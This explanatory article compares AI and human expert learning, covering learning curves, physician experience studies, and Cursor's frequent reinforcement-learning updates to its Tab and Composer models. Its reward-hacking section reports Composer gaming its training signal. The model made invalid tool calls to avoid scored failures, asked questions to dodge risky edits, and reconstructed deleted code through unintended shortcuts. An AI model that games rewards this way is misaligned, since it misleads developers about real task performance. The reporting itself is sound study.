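# Iteration Speed and Compounding Advantage: How AI Systems and Human Experts Learn

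## What iteration speed and compounding advantage mean

Iteration speed is the number of times a learner can act, get feedback, update and act again in a given period. Developers can retrain some AI systems in weeks or even hours and give the result to every running copy, while a human professional improves over years and has to teach colleagues separately. A compounding advantage is a lead that grows because earlier gains raise the rate of later gains. A large difference in iteration speed may sometimes produce such a lead, but depending on the task, faster learning can also produce a lead that stays constant in proportion, or no lasting lead.

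In medicine, by contrast, what a clinician learns from a case stays with that clinician until they pass it on. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied the records of 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 US Veterans Affairs hospitals. On average, they tested 9% of patients with shortness of breath for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). In the ten days after a physician diagnosed one in such a patient, that physician's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ly detected no such change over the following 50 days. The data do not show whether the extra tests corrected a habit of testing too little or were an overreaction, so the change may not count as learning. Some cases do seem to have a more lasting effect. *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic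 non-cancer pain*, a review of interview studies, quotes a clinician who became "more guarded" after a hospital patient died from injecting crushed oxycodone.

Curiosity, a model built by the health-records company Epic Systems, treats a patient's chart as a sequence of events and predicts what comes next. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which Epic trained on de-identified records from a pool covering more than 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that about 310 healthcare organisations in four countries were contributing to that pool by August 2025. The second version appeared six months after the first. It was better at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days (0.799 against 0.772, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and its errors in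 predicting laboratory values were 18 to 46% smaller, but it was slightly worse at predicting new cases of asthma. Anyone who runs the new version gets all of these changes at once.

### Weights, training and copies

Curiosity is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights hold what the network has learned. Training adjusts the weights. The network produces an output, and an algorithm calculates how far it fell short and shifts the weights a little so that the next output comes closer.

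The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the training of general-purpose models into two main stages. In pre-training, a model works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with far less computation. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score might depend on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, or on which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

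After training, the developer deploys the model, usually as many copies. A copy is one running instance, and all copies of a version share the same weights. The developer can train once and replace the weights everywhere, so teaching a million copies takes little more effort than teaching one.

A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until a new version replaces it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a conventional model never learns and talks to users at the same time. A user can correct a model mid-conversation and get better answers for the rest of it, but the correction does not change the weights. The separation between learning and use is starting to weaken. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which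 a language model edits its own weights. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Repairing deliberate damage still falls short of learning a new job through practice.

### The learning loop

An AI system learns from experience in four steps: it acts, gets feedback, is updated and is redeployed. Composer, a programming model made by the software company Cursor, goes through these steps quickly. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, copies of the model suggest changes to programmers' code. Feedback comes from what the programmers do next, usually within an hour, such as keeping the change or sending an annoyed reply. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from these exchanges into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new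 version and, if nothing important has got worse, replaces the old one with it.

The whole process takes about five hours. This is Composer's loop time, the time for one full turn of the learning loop, so its iteration speed is at most four or five turns a day. A physician's loop has no separate redeployment step, because the person who learned from the last patient also sees the next one.

Loop time is easy to misjudge from the outside because successive turns of the loop can overlap, which lets a developer release versions more often than a lesson from any one patient can reach the model. Curiosity's two versions came out six months apart, but the training records for the second stop in April 2025, so its most recent case was about sixteen months old when the model was released in August 2026. The emergency physician is much faster than Curiosity if speed is measured only by how soon one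 case changes later behaviour. Curiosity's advantage is the enormous number of cases in each turn, though it learned from charts of what clinicians had done rather than from its own actions.

Some of the waiting would remain even with faster computers. Nagarathnam and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict death within a year of an outpatient visit, which required patients whose visits were more than a year in the past.

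### Thinking faster, learning faster and pulling ahead

People often treat three claims as one: that AI thinks faster than human experts, that it learns faster, and that its lead over them grows.

Thinking faster means finishing a given task in less time. This can be a system's entire advantage over human experts, as *BoxMind* (2026) shows with a system that plans strategy for elite boxers. The system's performance scores did not differ significantly from those of human experts (p = 0.111, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in nine if the two were equal), though this does not prove that they were equal. The practical benefit was speed, because coaches at a tournament have little time to review video of the next opponent and BoxMind produces a plan at once. It would keep this benefit even if it never improved again.

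Learning faster can mean improving more in the same period or improving more per example, which is known as sample efficiency. An AI system can improve more than a human expert in the same period while improving far less per example. The physicians in Ly's study saw an average of 56.5 patients with shortness of breath over the years it covered, while Epic's model had records from hundreds of millions of patients.

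Whether an AI system builds a growing lead over human experts depends on how both perform over time. The system could learn faster than experts for a few years, then run out of things to learn while they catch up. It could also start so far behind that faster learning only closes the gap.

The strong position combines all three claims and adds that the lead compounds. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) thought that models able to learn on the job and pool their lessons might quickly amount to a superintelligence, but that such learning was years off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development and warns that systems able to design their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Doubters accept much of the speed-up but dispute where it leads. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*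 calls self-improvement real but denies that it brings a sudden takeoff. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that systems have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures, and that people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

### A fixed lead and a compounding advantage

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of lead. A professional and an AI system both start with zero skill and gain one point for each turn of the learning loop. The professional completes one turn a year and the AI system completes ten. The AI system has 10 points to the professional's 1 after a year, and 50 to 5 after five years. The gap has grown from 9 points to 45, but this is a fixed lead because the ratio stays constant at ten to one.

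Now suppose that what the AI system learns each year doubles the value of its turns in the next.

| End of year | Professional | AI, turns always worth 1 point | AI, value of a turn doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 (10 times ahead) | 10 (10 times ahead) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 (10 times) | 30 (15 times) |
| 3 | 3 | 30 (10 times) | 70 (23 times) |
| 5 | 5 | 50 (10 times) | 310 (62 times) |

The last column shows a compounding advantage. Its iteration speed is ten turns a year, the same as in the column beside it, so the ratio grows only because turns become more valuable each year. The ratio depends just as much on the value of the professional's turns. If that also doubled every year, perhaps because the whole profession's methods were improving, the professional would have 31 points after five years and the ratio would be back to ten.

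A lead can also shrink. If the task allows no more than 50 points, the steadily improving AI system reaches that limit in year five and stops improving. By year ten, the professional has 10 points and trails by a factor of five instead of ten. Headroom is the gap between the best current performance and the best possible performance, and a fast learner uses it up first. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a related argument about rival AI models, predicting that they will converge as they approach the limits of what human text can teach. It is less certain about models trained by reward, and it acknowledges that competitive games may continue to favor whoever has more computing power.

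The evidence from real training runs is inconclusive. *OptProver* (2026) trained a theorem-proving model over repeated rounds and found that most of the improvement came in the first. Later rounds added less and less because the remaining problems were hard. *KARL* (2026) found no such levelling off in an AI agent that answers questions by searching documents. The agent's score on one biomedical test rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds. But three rounds are few, and continued improvement counts as compounding only if the gains themselves grow.

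In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) sets a stricter standard for AI systems that help build their successors. A system makes a "recursive gain" only if its successor can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time without recursive gains if more people and machines join the effort faster than the work becomes harder.

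### Four questions to ask of a comparison with experts

A fair comparison measures the human experts and the AI system at the same time. Researchers often measure people once and then compare that score with one new model after another. This frozen baseline leaves out whatever the people have learned since. In the table above, someone who measured the professional in year one and the steady AI system in year five would report a fiftyfold lead, when the true lead was tenfold.

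Both sides also need the same information, or at least the reader needs to know how it differed. A model working from coded records can't see that a patient looks grey and frightened, as a physician at the bedside can, but it may have years of history that the physician has no time to read. Information can differ even between two versions of one system. For predictions of how long a patient would stay in hospital, the earlier Curiosity model received the main diagnosis as part of its input and the later one did not.

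Showing that one side is learning faster takes at least two measurements of each side. BoxMind's scores compare performance at one point in time, so they give a level of performance rather than a rate of improvement. The Curiosity results include two measurements for the model and none for physicians, so they show that the model improved but not that it gained on physicians.

The hardest question is whether the effect of iteration speed can be separated from the effects of more computing power, more data and better methods. It cannot be for Curiosity, because Epic changed many things between the two versions. It made the model about four times as large, used 2.2 times as much computation, added 49 million children and new kinds of data such as blood pressure readings, doubled the length of chart the model can take in, and improved the training procedure. Any of these might explain the better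 predictions. Cursor's evidence comes closer, because the company ran a controlled comparison among its users. After the new training, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. This shows that retraining on user feedback helped, but not that retraining every five hours was better than retraining once a week. To test that, Cursor would have to give two copies of one model the same data and computing power and update one of them more often. Jackson and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference. When updates are frequent, the feedback concerns the current version's behaviour, while training on older feedback carries more risk of pushing a habit past the point where it helps.

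## How human experts and professions learn

People usually improve quickly when they start practising a skill, and then more and more slowly. Psychologists call the graph of this improvement a learning curve. On many tasks it roughly follows the power law of practice, under which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time needed by about the same proportion. Suppose a task takes someone 100 minutes at first and every doubling cuts the time by 20%. The second attempt takes 80 minutes, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. The thousandth takes about 11, and another thousand attempts would save only about two minutes, so the person would seem to have reached a plateau long before.

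Complication rates in childbirth seem to follow a similar curve. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) describes a study by Epstein and colleagues in which complication rates fell by 0.21% for each year of a doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11% for each year of the second and 0.05% for each year of the third. The yearly improvement in the third decade was about a quarter of that in the first.

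People also forget. As Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, people lose the most in the first minutes and hours after learning, and forget the rest much more slowly. Relearning is usually faster than learning the first time, but human experts still have to spend some of their practice keeping what they already know. An AI model loses nothing between updates, although an update can make it worse at some things.

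### Deliberate practice

Training can produce very large gains. In an early experiment by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues, a college student could at first recall about seven random digits, which is typical, and could recall 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Ericsson later argued that differences between expert performers come largely from how much deliberate practice they have done.

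The term "deliberate practice" had a narrow meaning at first. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe how it works in classical music. A teacher assesses one student, sets a goal the student can hold in mind, such as how a passage should sound, and chooses an exercise that gives immediate feedback. The student plays, hears the difference between the attempt and the goal, and tries again. This learning loop is very fast, repeating many times an hour, and the teacher checks every week that it is producing useful progress. Most professionals have nothing like it, and Ericsson and Harwell class simply doing one's job as "naïve practice".

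Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested Ericsson's claim in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 88 studies. They corrected some of its figures in a 2018 *Corrigendum*. After the correction, the amount of deliberate practice explained 14% of the variation in people's performance overall. The share was 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions.

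Ericsson and Harwell object that the meta-analysis counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. When they kept only studies that met their criteria for practice and for measuring performance, the share of performance differences explained by practice rose to 29%, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, reply that the definition of deliberate practice keeps changing. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis, including some he had previously cited as support. The 61% figure depends heavily on which studies one includes and how unreliable one assumes their measurements are, so it is weak evidence that practice explains most of the differences.

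These percentages compare people and do not measure how much any one person gains from training. Every surgeon might improve enormously through practice even if hours of practice have little to do with how surgeons rank. The 1% for professions may also be partly because professional performance is hard to measure and little of a working day resembles a music student's practice session.

People differ greatly in how much they gain from the same amount of practice. Hambrick and colleagues cite a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club in which players who reached master level reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice. Two people can go through the learning loop the same number of times and reach very different levels of skill, unlike two copies of the same AI model.

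### When experience produces good judgment

People learn from practice only if there is something to learn and the results reveal it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The two researchers agreed on these conditions even though Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition worked.

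A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has been to many fires, so both conditions hold. Someone picking stocks has neither the cues nor the feedback, because if public information could predict a share's rise, the price would already have risen. Long-term political forecasting also fails to meet the conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated specialists for years and found that their long-range predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein took this to mean that the task was impossible, though Tetlock's result concerns distant events and is little evidence about forecasts a few months ahead.

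The same pattern appears in James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in professional life. They also warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether a task falls within their expertise.

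Some feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions kept coming true. With faster feedback, he would have become more confident and infected more people.

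Modern medicine has milder versions of the problem. A wrong diagnosis may never come to light, or another doctor may discover it and never tell the first. In a companion article to Caddick and colleagues' review, Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) cite a report that physicians often learn by chance whether their diagnoses were right, for example by running into a colleague or receiving a subpoena in a malpractice case. The feedback they do get can be one-sided. Caddick and colleagues describe a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause bleeding. After one of their patients on warfarin had a severe bleed, physicians were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to patients with an irregular heartbeat for at least a year. They could see the bleed, but they could not identify the patients who would have had a stroke without the drug.

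In tasks where the available cues predict outcomes only weakly, simple formulas have matched or beaten experts for decades. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians in 8, and neither in 65. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians used personality test scores to make a diagnosis. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained only knowledge the clinicians already had, but applied it the same way every time. Iteration speed has little to do with this kind of advantage, which is fixed and requires no further learning.

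### Few cases, unclear feedback and new situations

People can learn a lot from a few examples. A child does not need to see thousands of dogs and cats to tell them apart. In several studies that Caddick and colleagues review, primary care and emergency physicians thought of a few possible diagnoses within seconds or minutes of meeting a patient, and were usually right. They do this by matching the patient to earlier ones, or to a general picture of a disease formed from them. Forgetting may even help, because losing the details of individual patients makes it easier to keep the pattern they share.

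People can learn from few examples, but this ability is hard to separate from a tendency to jump to false conclusions. In one experiment, family medicine residents practised reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that came with short descriptions of the patients. When a later patient shared an irrelevant feature with an earlier one, such as the same job, the residents were more likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, which was wrong for the new patient.

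Klein's study of fire commanders shows how people learn from more than their direct experience. Under pressure, the commanders usually thought of only one option, although Klein had expected them to compare two. They recognised the type of fire, pictured how the obvious plan would play out, and then used it, adjusted it or moved on to the next most plausible plan. They drew on more than a decade of experience, some of it imagined, because they had spent years thinking and talking about fires they had not fought.

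Talking also helps when the feedback is ambiguous. A commander who puts out a fire after it has destroyed half a building cannot rerun the fire to see if another plan would have saved more, but colleagues can imagine the alternatives. A typical verdict, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that the fire would have spread less under a different commander. Colleagues can consider the wind, the building and the late arrival of a second crew, which a measure of the area burned leaves out, though their comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Klein's "premortem" lets a project team get feedback on a failure that has not happened. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why.

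Experts can apply some of what they know to new situations. Novices tend to sort problems by surface details, while experts sort them by underlying principles, which are more likely to hold in unfamiliar cases. Good diagnosticians also notice when a patient fits no familiar category, and then slow down and search for the answer. Klein stresses how well experts recognise the unfamiliar, while Kahneman stresses how often they apply real knowledge to questions it doesn't cover, as when an analyst who understands a company assumes they also know whether its shares are cheap. Both seem right about different jobs. Weather forecasters and structural engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, are generally good at declining questions outside their field.

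In 2009, Kahneman and Klein listed what building a statistical formula requires, including a body of similar cases, an outcome that someone can measure and conditions that are unlikely to change. General-purpose AI models can now attempt many tasks for which nobody has assembled similar cases, so these requirements leave fewer tasks to humans alone than they once did. AI developers still need to meet them to know whether a model is improving.

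### Years of practice and quality of care

If experience alone made experts better, the longest-serving physicians would give the best care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic review*, looked for evidence of this in English-language studies published between 1966 and June 2004. They included any study that measured physicians' knowledge or quality of care and recorded their age or years since graduation. They sorted the 62 evaluations they found by the direction of the result. NEJM Clinician notes that they did not pool the numbers in a standard meta-analysis because the studies measured too many different things.

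Performance fell with experience on every measure in 32 of the 62 evaluations, and on some measures in another 13. Only two showed any steady improvement. The pattern barely changed when the reviewers looked only at studies with the most objective measures.

Ajmi and Aase repeated the exercise for studies published from June 2004 to November 2020 and got a very different picture.

| With more experience, performance was | Choudhry and colleagues (62 evaluations) | Ajmi and Aase (63 evaluations) |
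|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| No different | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | no such category |

Ajmi and Aase conclude that there is no clear overall link between physicians' experience and quality of care, with safety as the exception. Of 11 safety studies, six found that more experienced physicians did better on at least some measures, five found no difference and none found that they did worse. Four of the six positive studies covered only surgical patients. A study outside the safety group, of more than 1.1 million patients and 3,314 surgeons, found that the risk of death within 30 days fell with each additional decade of the surgeon's age.

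Part of the gap between the two reviews comes from what the studies measured. Most of the earlier studies tested knowledge or asked physicians whether they followed recommended treatments, while most of the later ones looked at what happened to patients. The gap is smaller among studies of patients' health alone. An experienced physician who departs from a guideline for a good reason also scores lower on adherence, even if the patient benefits. The older physicians in the 2005 review had trained before evidence-based medicine became standard, so their poor results may reflect when they trained more than how long they had worked.

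Neither review is strong evidence about learning itself. Both count results without weighing how large the effects were, and nearly all the underlying studies compare older and younger physicians at one time instead of following the same people. Ajmi and Aase did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included. A newer review, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues' *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (2026), assessed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients and rated none as having a low risk of bias. It found a familiar split: patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of non-surgical care tended to favour younger physicians.

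Surgery fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most of medicine does. Surgeons repeat similar operations, and bleeding or a torn vessel is obvious at once. Repetitions may matter more than years of experience. In a study of 356 heart specialists who open blocked arteries, which Ajmi and Aase also review, those who did more procedures had lower death rates, but time since medical school made no difference. Iteration speed seems to have helped these doctors, although better specialists may also have attracted more patients.

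Experience helps less when the right answer changes. Caddick and colleagues describe a study of an American certification exam in which older physicians did worse on questions where the standard of care had changed over the previous 30 years, but no worse on questions where it had stayed the same. The study is old, and continuing education has changed since, but it suggests that the older physicians had retained what they learned and missed later changes.

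### How a profession learns

A profession needs a way to spread one member's discovery to the rest. Researchers test and publish it, expert committees turn a body of findings into guidelines, and teachers pass these on to newcomers. Practising members have to catch up through courses, journals and colleagues, and some retire without catching up.

Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not explain how. Researchers interviewed the nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were responding to. Some of these had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme, which spread widely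 through the profession. New nurses could then study what experienced nurses had learned over years of practice. Each still had to learn it individually, and the interviews no doubt missed some of what the experienced nurses knew.

After a new standard is published, a physician still has to hear about it, learn how to apply it, agree with it, feel able to carry it out and break the habit of doing something else, according to Caddick and colleagues. If 80% of the physicians who reached each step completed it, only about a third would follow the standard. The 80% is invented and real percentages vary, but the example shows how a profession can adopt a good idea slowly even when no one is especially stubborn.

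Age can make a large difference at these hurdles. In a Taiwanese study of antibiotics for children with urinary infections, physicians under 35 followed the guidelines in 87% of their prescribing, compared with 45% for those over 55. If older physicians do not change, their practices will persist until they leave, and with careers of 35 years, retirement replaces only about 3% of a profession each year. Retirement also removes people whose judgment took decades to build, which matters more in surgery than in fields where standards change quickly.

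Older physicians may have good reason to change their minds less readily, because someone who has seen thousands of patients should give less weight to one more. *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses* describes a randomised survey in which some physicians read a report of a single case before making decisions about simulated emergencies. In every clinical area tested, the report changed the answers of physicians with up to five years' experience. Among those with more than 15 years, none of the 25 comparisons showed a significant change. The breakdown by experience was exploratory, and a nonsignificant result does not prove that senior physicians ignored the case.

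The delay between a finding and its routine use is hard to measure because it depends heavily on which start and end dates one chooses. The psychologist Paul Meehl reported in 1954 that simple statistical predictions were nearly always more accurate than clinicians' judgments. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein wrote that formulas had largely replaced loan officers' judgment, but they still expected substantial resistance elsewhere. The delay in lending was therefore at most 55 years, and possibly much less, because lenders may have switched long before 2009. Lenders also needed computers and good records, in addition to Meehl's finding.

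Medical specialists in the United States used to sit an exam every 6 to 10 years to stay certified, even though psychologists had found that people remember more when they take frequent tests with feedback. The American Board of Anesthesiology began piloting short questions throughout the year in 2014, and by mid-2020 all 24 specialty boards had announced programmes of their own. Six years is quick for a change that affects most of the country's nearly one million physicians, but that figure leaves out the time between the research and the pilot, and the time some boards still needed to switch after their announcements. Under the new programmes, a physician who gets a question wrong finds out immediately and can look up the current standard of care the same day.

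## How an AI system is retrained from its own use

Cursor retrains two programming models, Tab and Composer, on how users respond to them. Tab suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Composer is an agent that takes a request, such as fixing a bug, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the company's accounts of its retraining use the old names.

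### Tab and the choice to show nothing

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Each time a user types a character or moves the cursor, the model shows either a suggestion or nothing. Showing nothing is often right, because the code on the screen may not reveal what the user wants to do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting.

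One remedy is a separate filter, such as the one GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used in 2022. A small statistical model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to withhold suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model acts with some randomness and each action receives a numerical reward.

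A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, 100 suggestions earn 30 points from the 40 acceptances and lose 15 from the 60 rejections, so showing them is better than showing nothing. At 10%, they earn 7.5 points and lose 22.5. With rewards of 0.9 for an acceptance and −0.1 for a rejection, the threshold would be 10%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

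Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. At its average rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Together, these two figures, both reported by Cursor itself, mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming they used both models equally. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab seems to have improved mainly by leaving out bad suggestions. That is useful to someone trying to concentrate, but it is a narrower improvement than writing better code.

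### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's loop, from recording users' responses to replacing the model, takes about five hours. Before a new version replaces the old one, it has to pass tests that include CursorBench, the company's collection of programming tasks.

A Tab user accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds. Composer's users take longer, and their responses are harder to interpret. A programmer might delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one without noticing the fault. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say that making progress requires large batches of data.

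The gains in Cursor's A/B test were small. Edits survived about 2% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these results itself and didn't give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of updates that produced them. It is therefore unclear how much Composer gains from one round of retraining, or whether later rounds add as much as earlier ones.

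The loop may also slow as Composer becomes more capable. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a complete piece of work. This matters to Cursor's business because agents now bring in the vast majority of its revenue, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Faster chips can shorten the training step, but users still can't review work until the agent has done it.

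### Why the data must be fresh

Training data are on-policy when they come from the version of the model that the developer is about to update. A policy gradient algorithm uses actions that the current model took to estimate how the average reward would change if the weights moved slightly. After an update the model acts differently, so the old data no longer describe its behaviour.

Suppose Tab suggests a comment at the top of every new file, users reject nearly all of these suggestions, and one update makes them rare. If Cursor then trained on the same rejections again, the algorithm would push further against suggestions that had mostly stopped, and Tab might stop suggesting anything in new files. The old records would also contain no reactions to whatever Tab had started doing instead. Cursor would therefore have to redeploy quickly to train Tab well, even if it didn't care how soon users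 got the improvements.

Developers with little data may still do better by reusing some of it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 100 scenarios in which another model tried to talk it into breaking its instructions. Their system stored each conversation and reused it in later updates, with a correction for its age. With one common training method, results improved as the researchers raised the maximum age from 1 update to 5 and then 25, but training became unstable at 50. With another method, training was still stable at 50. Cursor gets tens of millions of Tab requests per cycle, so it has much less need to risk instability by reusing old data.

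### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, even if the reward came from a mistake in the developer's scoring.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example in which the call was invalid. Composer was therefore penalized for failing at a task but not for making an invalid call, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

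A less obvious problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could lose points for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question, so it began asking questions to put off risky edits. Questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a change the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

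The same behaviour could distort Cursor's headline result, the proportion of edits that survive. That proportion can rise because the edits are better or because the model avoids difficult ones, and the published comparison does not include how many edits each version made. The fall in dissatisfied replies is some evidence that the edits improved, since people who wanted code and got questions would probably have complained.

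Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model trains on live use, but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. Each hack then works like a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users can see and that the reward captures. In both of Composer's hacks, though, the flaw was in Cursor's scoring, and the behaviour continued until engineers changed it. Until then, retraining several times a day would keep strengthening the behaviour, much as faster feedback would have made the typhoid physician more confident. Frequent retraining also meant that a repaired reward could start to take effect within hours.

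Larger training runs have the same problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In two cases, Composer used impressive programming techniques that Cursor did not want to teach. In one, it found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what the missing function had looked like. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode (the machine-readable form of a program) to reconstruct the code it needed.

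### Forgetting and regressions that tests miss

All of a model's skills share the same weights, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that the damage is proportional to how far the update moves the model. *Cortex* (2026) found that freezing some of the weights was not enough to preserve earlier edits to a model, because the frozen weights still take part in computations that later updates change. Rehearsing old questions during later training helped substantially.

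A model needs to discard outdated information as well as avoid forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. They identified facts that had changed across Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026, and updated the model on those facts in stages. After each stage, they scored its answers from 0 to 1 on both the changed facts and a separate set that had stayed the same.

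One training method, self-distillation, pulls each new version of the model towards its predecessor to keep it stable, but in this test the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO learned new facts while doing less harm to old ones. Self-distillation did better than GRPO when the researchers trained the model to predict from company filings whether a share price would rise over the next 30 days, a task with extremely noisy feedback. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from near 50% to about 62%, while the model got worse with GRPO. The best way to update a model therefore depends on what has changed and how reliable the feedback is, which makes it harder to design a single automatic procedure for all updates.

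The Wikipedia experiment also shows how a regression can go unnoticed. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, keeping the versions that scored best on a test of changed facts. The score on that test rose from 0.18 to 0.24, but a separate check by the researchers showed that the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The method could not detect this loss because its own test included no unchanged facts.

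Cursor tests every new version of Composer, but its tests can't cover everything programmers do. The company says that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well, or how much effort the model puts into an easy task. Small losses can also accumulate over frequent updates. If each update lowered performance on some type of task by 0.1 percentage points, a test of 500 such tasks would miss the change, since chance alone shifts the score by about two points. After a month of four updates a day, the loss would be 12 points. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one could miss this decline, but would see it in a comparison with last month's version.

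### How often frontier models change

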